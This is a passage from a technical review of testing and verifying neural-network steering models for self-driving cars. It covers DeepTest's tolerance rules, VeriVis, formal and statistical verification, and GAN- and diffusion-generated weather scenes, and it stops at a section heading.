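The Udacity scores were RMSE values, as a simple comparison confirms. Du and colleagues found that a model that always steers straight ahead has an RMSE of 0.2076 on the test set, which is an MSE of 0.043. If its score of 0.06 were an MSE, Chauffeur, the third-placed entry, would have done worse than that model. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues also list the 0.06 as an RMSE in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*. The mix-up probably happened because ARiSE-Lab's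 scripts take the square root of the MSE and then print the result under the label "mse".

The scripts that measure accuracy do not show which number the team used in the tolerance rule. At λ = 5, the tolerance for Chauffeur was 3.4 degrees if the team used the true MSE, or 13.7 degrees if it used the mislabelled 0.06.

The violation counts suggest that the larger tolerance, 13.7 degrees, is the better guess, though this is only a rough check. If the errors were normally distributed and the tolerance used the true MSE, raising λ from 1 to 10 should leave about one violation in 200. At the strictest filter setting, DeepTest reported 15,666 violations for simple transformations at λ = 1, so about 77 should have remained at λ = 10, but it reported none. Zero is even less likely because Chauffeur's errors seem to include more large outliers than a normal distribution would. In *Comparing Offline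 and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chauffeur's average absolute error is 60% of its RMSE, compared with 80% for a normal distribution.

By the drift formula given earlier, a steering error of 3.4 degrees moves a car at 20 mph about 0.8 metres sideways in one second. An error of 13.7 degrees moves it about 3.2 metres, nearly the width of a lane.

Both figures depend on the 25-degree unit, which may be wrong too. ARiSE-Lab's script takes its labels from a field called "steering_wheel_angle" without rescaling them. ROS's *SteeringReport*, a standard message format for robot software, has a field of the same name in radians. If the Udacity car used that format, one unit is 57 degrees at the steering wheel. In a typical car the front wheels turn only about a fifteenth as far, so the tolerance there would be about 2 degrees or 0.5 degrees. The tolerance could therefore plausibly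 be anywhere from half a degree to almost 14 degrees.

Another problem with tying the tolerance to each model's own error is that the least accurate model gets the largest tolerance. The paper lists errors of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. If these are RMSE values and the rule squares them correctly, Epoch may be twice as far off as Rambo before DeepTest reports an error. The tolerance also depends on who measures the model. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* reports an RMSE of 0.092 for Chauffeur, compared with Udacity's 0.058, which would raise its tolerance at λ = 5 from 3.2 to 5.1 degrees.

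### What DeepTest reported

At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors in the three models: 330 from simple transformations, 4,448 from fog, 741 from rain and 820 from the combination search. (The paper's text swaps the fog and rain figures, but its tables consistently give the ones used here.) The next table shows how the counts change with λ. Its two tolerance columns are for a model with a listed error of 0.06.

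| λ | Tolerance if 0.06 is the MSE | Tolerance if 0.06 is the RMSE | Simple | Fog | Rain | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 1.5° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 2.1° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 3.4° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 4.7° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The total falls from 39,690 at λ = 1 to 3,464 at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues give no safety reason for choosing λ = 5, so the total of 6,339 depends on that choice and does not measure how many faults the models have. The count also depends on ε, ranging from 95 to 641 for simple transformations at λ = 5.

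Raising the tolerance λ from 1 to 10 removes 99% of the rain errors but only 69% of the fog errors. Most of the rain errors were therefore fairly small and would have disappeared under a slightly higher tolerance. Many of the fog errors were large enough to count under any tolerance in the table.

The errors are also very unevenly spread across the models:

| Model | Simple | Fog | Rain | Search | Total |
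|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 152 | 201 | 650 | 89 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 129 | 135 | 64 | 65 | 393 |
| Rambo | 49 | 4,112 | 27 | 666 | 4,854 |

Rambo's errors in fog make up 65% of all the errors DeepTest reported. Fog lowers contrast, so the differences between frames that Rambo uses to steer are probably too faint. Using these differences may also explain why Rambo had only 15 brightness errors while Chauffeur had 97, because brightening both frames equally mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In rain, unlike in fog, Chauffeur made more errors than Rambo, with 650 against 27. Developers could use these results to see which conditions each model needs work on, and should not expect a model that does well in rain to do well in fog.

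Epoch has the fewest errors, although it is the least accurate of the three models on ordinary images. This may be partly because it was tested with a looser tolerance, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking the models by safety.

These counts cannot be converted to failure rates, because the paper does not state how many foggy or rainy images the models received. Only the combination search allows a rough estimate. If DeepTest tested each image from that search on the model it was made for, Rambo failed on 77% of its images, Chauffeur on 35% and Epoch on 29%. These rates do not predict how often the models would fail in ordinary driving, because the search looks for images unlike the earlier ones.

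### Who decides what is a false positive

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false positives, cases where the model's steering was safe. That is 2% overall, but the share varies from 0.8% for fog to 8% for simple transformations. In one published example, the image was shifted by 50 pixels and Epoch's new steering angle was acceptable.

The 2% false positive rate is less reliable than it looks, because the people who built the tool also judged its results. They looked at still images with arrows for the steering angle, which makes small differences hard to judge. They acknowledge that the check was subjective and report that they all agreed, but they mention no written criteria or outside judges. A low false positive rate is plausible if the tolerance was 13.7 degrees, since few errors that large are harmless. If it was 3.4 degrees, 2%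 seems too low, because human drivers can differ by that much on the same bend.

Also, nobody reviewed the images that passed DeepTest, so the number of dangerous outputs it missed is unknown.

### Retraining Epoch

Tian and colleagues also tested whether retraining on altered images improves a model. They added fog and rain to images from a Udacity recording, retrained Epoch on a random 66% of these images together with its original training data, and tested it on the rest.

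| Epoch's error | Unchanged images | Foggy images | Rainy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The paper labels these values MSE, but the 0.10 for unchanged images matches Epoch's listed accuracy, so they are probably also RMSE. If so, on the 25-degree scale, the typical error fell from 4.5 to 2.5 degrees in fog and from about 3.3 to 1.8 degrees in rain.

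The model improved substantially and did not get worse on clear images. However, the random split makes the test too easy. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so most test images had a near-copy in the training set with the same artificial fog or rain. After retraining, Epoch did better in rain (0.07) than on unchanged images (0.09). Rain does not make a road easier to follow, so the model had probably learned this footage to some extent. A fairer test would use a different road and, ideally, real rain.

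The experiment also does not show that finding errors helped, because the team retrained Epoch on a random sample of foggy and rainy images, whether or not the model had failed on them. Adding fog to the training data without running DeepTest might have worked just as well.

### Later relations for driving

A simple improvement is to use the same tolerance, in degrees, for every model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this with tolerances of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 degrees, again assuming that one unit is 25 degrees. They tested Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn, another Udacity entry, on 19 seed images ranging from sharp left turns to sharp right turns.

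They also replaced DeepTest's filter with a check on each seed image. For every image, they tried the 70 simple transformation settings and kept those that moved each model's steering by no more than 2.5 degrees, which left between 16 and 50 settings per image. They then combined the settings they had kept so that every pair appeared in at least one test image. This check discards any single change that a model handles badly, but it makes the remaining failures easier to interpret because they come from combining changes that were each harmless alone. For one seed image, 95 of 121 combinations moved Chauffeur's steering by more than the tolerance.

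DeepTest compared the three models with one another on the same changed images. They disagreed by more than 2.5 degrees on 85% of the 2,046 tests, by more than 5 degrees on 58% and by more than 7.5 degrees on 32%. The team did not try a larger tolerance. For four of the seed images, fewer than 3% of the tests still failed at 7.5 degrees, and the team took this as a sign that a looser rule would miss real errors, which assumes there are errors left to find. A better way to set the limit would be to work out how far a car can drift before it leaves its lane.

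Deng and colleagues criticise DeepTest for a more basic limit, which is that its relation can only require the output to stay the same. Many traffic rules require a driver to react when something changes. A model that ignores the road and always steers straight ahead would pass any test that compares its steering before and after the change, because its output never changes. DeepTest's comparison with the human driver catches such a model only where the driver steered sharply enough to exceed the tolerance.

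Their tool, RMT, lets a tester write such a rule in plain English, for example that the car should slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The software picks out the object, the change to the scene and the expected reaction, and turns them into a relation between the speed x₁ on the original image and x₂ on the changed one:

(x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 30%

It then pastes a pedestrian from another image at the edge of the road, or uses a generative model to remove or replace objects. A tester can also chain two rules, so that the car must slow down more when the pedestrian is closer. The 30% is a choice, like DeepTest's λ, but a tester can leave it out and require only that the speed falls.

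With seven rules and 942 road images, RMT created 3,846 tests for three models that predict steering or speed. The models violated the rules in 57%, 34% and 24% of the tests. To check whether these violations were real, the team asked 64 drivers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. The drivers considered most of the violations meaningful. This is better evidence than DeepTest's own review, because the drivers had not built the tool.

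DAVE-2 and the Udacity models tested here output only a steering value, so rules about slowing down cannot test them, but rules that require a change in steering could. NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 to steer back when the camera is off centre, so a view from further right should make it steer further left. A tester could check the direction of that correction without knowing the exact angle. Sideways shifts, which cause false positives in DeepTest, would then become useful tests.

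## VeriVis: checking every distinct image a transformation can produce

DeepTest tries only a few settings of each transformation. It tilts an image by 3 degrees, 6 degrees and so on, so it would miss a failure that occurs only at 4.5 degrees. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that a range of angles produces only finitely many different images, even though it contains infinitely many angles. Each pixel has a whole-number position and whole-number colour values from 0 to 255, so two angles that are close enough together give exactly the same image.

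VeriVis lists the transformation settings that produce different images and runs the model on each of those images. Some of its developers also worked on DeepXplore, but VeriVis needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It can therefore test models whose parameters are secret, and the team ran it on image-recognition services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

### The safety property

VeriVis takes a seed image x, a transformation T with a setting c (such as an angle) and a range C of allowed settings. A steering model f is locally safe for that image if

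|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c in C

The tolerance t is 0.1 in the published tests, or 2.5 degrees if one Udacity unit is 25 degrees. Unlike DeepTest's rule, this metamorphic relation compares the model's output on each transformed image with its own output on the seed image, so an unchanged image always passes. A model also passes if it is equally wrong on every version of the image.

To cover the whole range C, VeriVis computes a finite, ordered list of settings called the critical parameter values. Any setting between two neighbours on the list gives the same image as one of those neighbours, so a model that passes at every critical value passes everywhere in the range.

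### Brightness and rotation

Brightness is the simplest case. The transformation adds c to every pixel value p, rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 255:

new value = min(255, max(0, round(p + c)))

Adding a brightness shift c to a pixel with the value 90 gives 100 after rounding whether c is 10.2 or 10.4, and 101 when c is 10.6. Because every pixel starts from a whole number, all of them switch to the next value at the same c, so whole-number shifts produce every distinct image. There are 511 such shifts from −255, which turns any image black, to 255, which turns any image white. There are 201 from −100 to 100, or 200 without the zero shift, which leaves the seed image unchanged. These counts don't depend on the image's resolution.

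Rotation takes more work because the pixels move at different speeds. Each pixel follows a circle around the centre, and VeriVis rounds its position to the nearest point on the pixel grid. The rounded position changes only when the pixel crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. In a 100 × 100 image, a corner pixel moves about 2.4 pixels when the image tilts by 2 degrees, so it crosses only a few such lines. VeriVis calculates the angle of every crossing for every pixel and sorts all the angles into one list.

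The next table gives the growth rates for an image with n pixels. It also gives the largest number of distinct images for the 100 × 100 input of the DAVE-2 variants and the 192 × 256 input of Rambo.

| Transformation | Growth | Range tested | Images, DAVE-2 variants | Images, Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Constant | ±100 levels | 200 | 200 |
| Contrast | Constant | 0.5 to 2 times | 32,512 | 32,512 |
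| Translation | n | ±10 pixels | 400 | 400 |
| Black-out by a small mask | n | Any position | 6,400 | 40,592 |
| Rotation | n² | ±2 degrees | 8,370 | 106,722 |
| Scaling | n² | 0.99 to 1.01 times | 10,000 | 230,580 |
| Shear | n³ | ±0.01 | 5,140 | 238,824 |

The growth rates are upper limits. A 224 × 224 image has about 5 times as many pixels as a 100 × 100 image, so the n² limit would allow about 25 times as many rotated images. The actual number rises about 11 times, from 8,370 to 95,496. With a fixed range of angles, the length of each pixel's path grows in proportion to the image's width, so the total grows roughly as n to the power of 1.5.

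These counts also depend on moving whole pixels. Image software often blends neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture, so the colours change gradually with the angle and rotation can produce many more distinct images. The VeriVis guarantee for rotation does not cover blended images or what a tilted camera would record.

### Violations in Rambo and the DAVE-2 variants

Pei and colleagues tested Rambo and the three DAVE-2 variants from DeepXplore on Udacity test images. The table shows the average number of violations per seed image.

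| Transformation | DAVE-orig | DAVE-norminit | DAVE-dropout | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 35.6 | 79.0 | 56.1 | 89.7 |
| Contrast | 11,294.2 | 18,452.1 | 5,768.6 | 11,935.9 |
| Translation | 108.8 | 42.6 | 123.3 | 23.6 |
| Black-out | 2,530.5 | 539.5 | 1,866.8 | 65.4 |
| Rotation | 1,207.0 | 1,722.2 | 372.8 | 7,818.5 |
| Scaling | 303.5 | 783.3 | 7.6 | 4,286.1 |
| Shear | 51.4 | 258.1 | 504.6 | 5,561.2 |

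DAVE-orig, the variant closest to NVIDIA's design, violated the property on 14% of the images rotated by up to 2 degrees and 18% of those with shifted brightness. These averages come from only 10 seed images. Elsewhere the paper gives 1,360.5 rotation violations for the same model and range, 13% more than in its main results, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more robust.

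Widening the range to 3 degrees raised the number of rotation violations to 3,573.1. The number of distinct images grew by about half, so roughly half of the images tilted by 2 to 3 degrees must have failed. A loose camera mount could plausibly tilt the view that far.

Rambo did worst on brightness, failing on 45% of the shifts, although DeepTest had reported only 15 brightness errors for it. DeepTest only brightened images, while VeriVis also darkens them, and the two tools use different tolerances. Rambo's reliance on differences between frames may also have contributed to the failures, because if VeriVis changed only the newest frame, the difference would cover the whole image.

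Some of the other differences come from the test set-up. The image counts imply that the black-out mask was 21 pixels square, which covers over 4% of a DAVE-2 variant's input but less than 1% of Rambo's. Some violations under translation may be legitimate steering corrections for a sideways shift.

According to the abstract, VeriVis could verify about 31.7% of test images, meaning that it found no violation on them. This figure matches MobileNet's average over four transformations: two that thicken or thin bright areas, one that smooths the image and one that mirrors it. MobileNet is an image classifier, so the figure does not describe the steering models.

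### Exhaustive search and gradient search

Pei and colleagues found up to 64.8 times as many violations with VeriVis as with DeepXplore's gradient search when they tested brightness changes. That ratio overstates the practical advantage, because a tester needs only one violation to know that a model fails on a given image, and the ratio does not measure how often gradient search missed every violation. Exhaustive search is also fast for brightness changes. VeriVis checks all 200 images for Rambo in 1.6 seconds.

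A second experiment gives a stronger reason to check every value. On one image, MobileNet failed whenever the blur passed a certain strength, so a few tests would have located the limit. But passing and failing brightness levels were mixed together in no obvious pattern, so a tester who tried every tenth level could easily have missed the failures. Steering models might behave more smoothly, because they output a number instead of choosing a class, but the experiment did not test this.

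The time needed for exhaustive checking grows quickly. Checking every rotation of one image takes about four minutes for Rambo, so checking all 5,614 Udacity test images would take about 16 days on the team's laptop. Combining transformations multiplies the number of images to check, and rotation with brightness would give Rambo about 21 million per seed image.

### What the guarantee covers

When VeriVis finds no violation, none exists for that seed image, transformation and range of settings. Even the next frame of the same video needs a new check. Pei and colleagues also define global safety, which requires local safety on every possible input, but VeriVis cannot establish it because nobody can list every road scene. A model that passes on all the Udacity images may still fail on a road outside that dataset.

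The guarantee also covers only steering values, not the car's path. A steering bias of 0.09 that is always in the same direction passes every check, even if it would push the car out of its lane.

### Formal verifiers

Listing images works only when a transformation has one or two settings. A 100 × 100 colour image contains 30,000 values, and if each can independently rise or fall by one level or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Formal verifiers handle such sets by replacing each pixel value with a range, such as 99 to 101, and working out layer by layer which values each neuron can take. No image in the set can produce a steering output outside the final range.

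That range is usually too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for how values depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. A final range within the tolerance proves that the model is safe for the whole set, but a wider one may only mean that the calculation was too rough.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied this approach to a reduced DAVE network with two convolutional layers instead of five. It had 10,276 ReLUs, neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. When a neuron's range includes both signs, their tool, Neurify, first uses an approximation. If the result is too rough, it splits the neuron into a negative and a positive case and solves each separately. It also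 runs the network on any suspected violation to check that it is real. The team tested 10 images with a limit of one hour per check:

| Allowed change | Safe | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 1 level | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel by up to 2 levels | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel by up to 5 levels | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Brightness by up to 10 levels | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness by up to 100 levels | 1 | 7 | 2 |

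Neurify can check changes that affect each pixel independently, which VeriVis cannot. VeriVis is better for brightness changes, since 200 runs of the model would be enough to decide the two images that Neurify left undecided after an hour. The tolerance in these tests was 30 degrees, so a result could be "safe" despite a very large steering error.

*PRIMA* (2021) describes the first analysis of the full-size network, which has 107,032 neurons. Its method tightens the ranges by considering neurons in groups of three. When every pixel could change by up to 2 levels, the guaranteed steering range was 16.5 degrees wide on average, compared with 19.6 degrees for an older, much faster method. People can't see a change of 2 levels, so 16.5 degrees is a weak guarantee. Some of that width comes from the approximation, and the network's real range may be much narrower.

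### Training a network so that it can be verified

A network that learns with verification in mind allows much tighter guarantees. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained NVIDIA's architecture on the Udacity images to withstand rotations of up to 2 degrees. Their verifier divides the range of angles into small pieces and calculates the lowest and highest possible steering values for each. Training then minimises

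κ × (f(x′) − y)² + (1 − κ) × ((lower − y)² + (upper − y)²) / 2

Here x′ is a randomly rotated image, y is the human driver's steering, and "lower" and "upper" are the calculated limits for a small range of angles around that rotation. The weight κ balances ordinary accuracy against tight limits.

| Training | Average steering error | Width of guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 180° |
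| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 178° |
| With calculated limits | 5.36° | 5.43° |

The calculated range of 180 degrees covers every angle the network can output, so it proved nothing about the ordinary network. Training with the limits narrowed the range to 5.43 degrees and reduced accuracy only slightly. Verification took 0.11 seconds per image, and unlike VeriVis, the method covers rotation with blended pixels. But it needs the network's parameters and gives useful limits only after special training, so it would not help an outsider test a finished model.

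The average errors are several times those of the best Udacity entries on the 25-degree scale. This may be because Yang and colleagues read the steering values as radians, in which case their degrees do not match DeepTest's.

### The size of steering network that verifiers can handle

The largest of the four student networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified in 2026 had 101,888 ReLU neurons, nearly as many as the full-size network in *PRIMA*. The conditions were simulated fog, night and low sun. Instead of letting every pixel vary, they rendered a clear and a foggy image from the same position and blended them:

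image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then has to cover only the strength s, which it divides into 16 pieces. At many points along the route, it calculates how far any strength could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. The network passes if the average deviation is within a limit based on the lane's width.

The verifier's verdicts matched simulated driving in 10 of the 12 combinations of network, road and bad visibility. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane although the verifier had failed to certify the network. One reason is that the verifier allows the severity of the bad visibility to vary from point to point along the road, while each simulated drive kept it constant.

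The verifier also found excessive steering bias between the usual test settings. For a network trained only in clear conditions, low sun at full strength produced 37% of the permitted bias, but at a strength of 0.6 it produced 187%. This network left its lane on every simulated lap in low sun, so checking only full strength would have missed the problem.

One certified network had no safety margin left in low sun, where it drifted the full 0.67 metres available. The calculation measures only what the weather adds to the steering error, and this network already drifted about 0.4 metres in clear conditions. A blend of clear and foggy images may also look different from real fog of medium density.

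Verifiers for other tasks now work with much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 500 times as many as DAVE-2 but far fewer than the 2 billion in NVIDIA's compressed Alpamayo model. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had only two or three layers because deeper ones are hard to verify.

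The set of inputs affects the difficulty of verification as much as the number of parameters does. Of the benchmarks described, the closest to steering a car is a controller that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on its line. A second network generates those images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for the surroundings. The verifier therefore works with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The guarantee covers a range of aircraft positions, which is more useful than one about pixel noise, but it holds only for generated images.

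These guarantees also depend on the verifier being correct. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

### Statistical guarantees

Another way to get a guarantee is to run many simulated drives and calculate how far the observed success rate could be from the true one. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, did this in CARLA with a modified DAVE-2. They define safety as the probability that the car stays within set boundaries for the whole drive. To estimate it to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of being further off, they need

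n > (1 / (2θ²)) × ln(2/γ)

independent drives. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, that is 738 drives. An estimate to within 0.001 at the same γ would take about 1.8 million, because halving the error requires four times as many drives.

Their networks were Bayesian, meaning that each weight has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Drawing several sets of weights gives several steering decisions for the same image, and if these disagree, the network is uncertain. The team tried three ways of estimating the weights and trained all the networks at noon in clear weather. They then tested them on a roundabout in various weathers:

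| Method | Estimated probability of a safe drive (±0.05) |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions. Across the various weather conditions, its estimate was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain. The guarantee therefore applies only to the mix of conditions simulated, and a tester could raise the score by including fewer rainy drives.

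The formula would work equally well for the original DAVE-2, because it does not require a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is useful during the drive, when the car can respond to uncertainty in the network's predictions. In a separate test, the team placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and made the car slow down or brake when its steering decisions differed too much from one another. In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90. In the conditions it had trained on, the car completed its drives safely without unnecessary stops.

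## DeepRoad and its successors: generating snow, rain and night scenes

DeepTest made rain by drawing lines over a photograph, and fog by dimming the picture and mixing in a smoke-like pattern. But real fog gets denser with distance, and real rain wets the windshield and blurs the view. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that these differences make the test results hard to interpret. When a steering model fails on such an image, the model may have a fault, or the image may be unlike anything a camera would record. Simple filters also cannot produce snow, which changes the road and the trees in different ways.

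DeepRoad instead uses a neural network that learns from real footage what snow and heavy rain look like. Later researchers turned to diffusion models, which can add almost any weather or scenery from a text description. The results look much more like photographs, but a network that regenerates the whole image can also change the road, so the original steering angle may no longer be correct.

### Turning sun into snow without paired photographs

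DeepRoad generates images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce more convincing images.

This alone would produce believable snowy roads, but not the road in the seed image. The obvious way to teach a translation is with pairs of photographs that show the same spot in sun and in snow, with every car in the same place, but such pairs hardly exist. DeepRoad therefore uses UNIT, an existing method that needs only a set of sunny images and an unrelated set of snowy ones. UNIT assumes that a sunny and a snowy picture of the same scene share one underlying description, a list of numbers that captures the content but not the weather. For each type of weather it trains an encoder E, which turns an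 image into this description, and a generator G, which turns the description back into an image. If 1 stands for sun and 2 for snow, the snowy version of a sunny image x is

G₂(E₁(x))

Training has three goals:

- **Reconstruction.** G₁(E₁(x)) should return the original image, so the description has to keep the content of the scene.
- **Realism.** The discriminator for snow should not be able to tell G₂(E₁(x)) from a real snowy image.
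- **Round trip.** Translating an image to snow and back, G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x)))), should return the original.

The round trip discourages the generator from producing a different road, because the original would then be hard to recover. But a network could still recover the original if it bent every road slightly when adding snow and straightened it when removing the snow.

The team took 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from another of hard rain, and manually removed frames that showed moving wipers. Because the snow frames came from one video, all the generated snow imitates that recording.

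### Steering changes in generated snow and rain

For the longer conference version, Zhang and colleagues tested three models from the Udacity challenge: Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman. Their seed images came from two sunny highway recordings totalling 20,826 frames. They compared each model's steering angle for the generated image with its angle for the original, and counted an inconsistent behaviour when the two differed by more than a fixed number of degrees.

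| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Assuming the team tested every frame, snow changed the steering by more than 10 degrees on 56% of frames for Autumn, 23% for Chauffeur and 1.6% for Rwightman. Rwightman had ranked below the other two in the Udacity challenge, so a good score on sunny footage did not predict stable steering in snow. However, a model that reacts weakly to everything would also look stable in this test.

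Autumn's count in rain is 5,279 at every threshold, so rain never changed its steering by between 10 and 40 degrees. If rain affected the model more in some images than in others, the changes should be spread across a range of sizes. The identical counts look more like the result of an output stuck at an extreme value, or of a fault in the test set-up.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames, but some of its failures may be artefacts of the generated images, a problem DeepRoad was meant to solve. Autumn's input is optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If the generated snow or rain flickers from one frame to the next, the optical flow will include motion that was not in the original video.

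The thresholds also depend on the unit of the Udacity data, which is uncertain. If one unit were 25 degrees, a change of 40 degrees would cover most of the range from full left to full right, so the team probably read the values as radians at the steering wheel. If so, a 10-degree difference turns the front wheels by only about 0.7 degrees. By the drift formula given earlier, in one second this moves a car sideways about 16 centimetres at 20 mph and about 1.4 metres at 60 mph.

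### Refusing images unlike the training data

The conference version also describes a second tool, which checks images during the drive. If an image differs too much from the training data, the tool withholds it from the steering model, and the driver can take over.

Comparing raw pixels did not separate rainy and snowy images from the training images, so the tool first passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained to classify photographs. It extracts features that describe the image's content and others that describe its style, meaning textures and how they occur together. It then compresses both into three numbers and measures the image's average distance to the 100 nearest images in a random sample of 600 training images.

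With a distance limit of 2.5, the tool rejected 100% of real rainy images, 85% of snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones. Rejecting 21% of images in sunny weather would make a car hand over control far too often, unless it waited for several rejections in a row.

The choice of images may also partly explain the good result for rain and snow. The sunny images came from the same project as the training data, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube, so they also differed in camera and location. Footage from Udacity's own car in the rain would have been a fairer test.

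DeepRoad's checking tool would probably reject most of the generated images on which the steering models failed, because those images imitate the weather it rejects. The failures matter if the car has to drive in snow or heavy rain. If it only has to recognise such weather and hand over control, the quality of the check matters more.

### Diffusion models inside a driving simulator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, until it can turn random noise into a picture that fits a text prompt. Testers can use a ready-made model and type "dust storm" instead of collecting footage of one. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used this for closed-loop testing in Udacity's driving simulator:

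1. The simulator produces a camera image.
2. A generative network redraws it with different weather, season, time of day or scenery.
3. An automatic check compares the road in the two images and rejects the new one if the road has changed too much.
4. The steering model receives the new image, and the simulator carries out its command on the original road.

The simulator still calculates the car's motion, so it can tell exactly when the car leaves the road or hits something.

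The team compared three ways of redrawing the image. Instruction-editing changes the whole picture on a command such as "change season to autumn", and nothing specifically protects the road. Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else, which is easy in a simulator because the simulator records which pixels show road. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then lightly redraws the whole picture, guided by the original image's edges, so that the road and its surroundings fit together.

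For the automatic check, a separate network marks the road in both images. The check scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and discards images that score below 0.9. It rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from plain inpainting.

Diffusion models are slow, and the consecutive frames they generate can look very different. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a small, fast GAN to imitate each combination of nine conditions and three methods. The table gives the time for a test run of DAVE-2 with 2,000 simulation steps.

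| Method | Time per image | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the image | – | 15.7 minutes |
| Instruction-editing | 0.9 seconds | 76.9 minutes |
| Inpainting | 1.2 seconds | 53.2 minutes |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2.2 seconds | 74.1 minutes |
| Small GAN | 0.012 seconds | 16.0 minutes |

The small GANs add only 2% to the running time, but training them took over 150 GPU hours. The training is worthwhile for a tester who will reuse the same conditions many times.

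The team ran 108 simulations with four steering models: DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer vision transformer. They counted 600 failures, in which the car left its lane or hit an obstacle. The simulator's own weather and lighting conditions produced only 31. The increase per run is probably much smaller than these totals suggest, because each model had 27 runs with generated images and the simulator has few built-in conditions.

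Retraining on the generated images reduced failures in the simulator's conditions by 35% on average. This is better evidence than DeepTest's retraining experiment, because the test conditions did not come from the generator that made the training images. But there were only 31 failures before retraining, so the percentage is not very precise.

### Most failures came from the least realistic images

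The 600 failures are very unevenly spread across the three methods:

| Model | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing, whose images human raters found the least realistic. They found the images from inpainting with refinement the most realistic. DAVE-2 failed 107 times with instruction-editing and only four times with inpainting with refinement.

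Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the models. They also point out that instruction-editing moved the images further from the training data, which could cause many failures even if the images were realistic. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. For the three older models, it is safer to draw conclusions from the 46 failures with refinement than from all 472. The vision transformer failed about as often with refinement as with instruction-editing, so artefacts probably explain less of its behaviour.

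Inpainting has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the road's pixels unchanged. A night scene therefore shows a daylight road in dark surroundings. This tests whether the surroundings affect the model's steering, but not whether the model can follow a dark road.

The team also tried the method in CARLA with InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner. The generated scenes led to 25 red-light violations and three collisions with vehicles, while the unchanged scenes led to none. Some of the red-light violations may not be the model's fault. The automatic check compares the shape and position of objects, so it could pass a scene in which a traffic light kept its shape but lost its red colour.

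### Whether the original steering angle still holds

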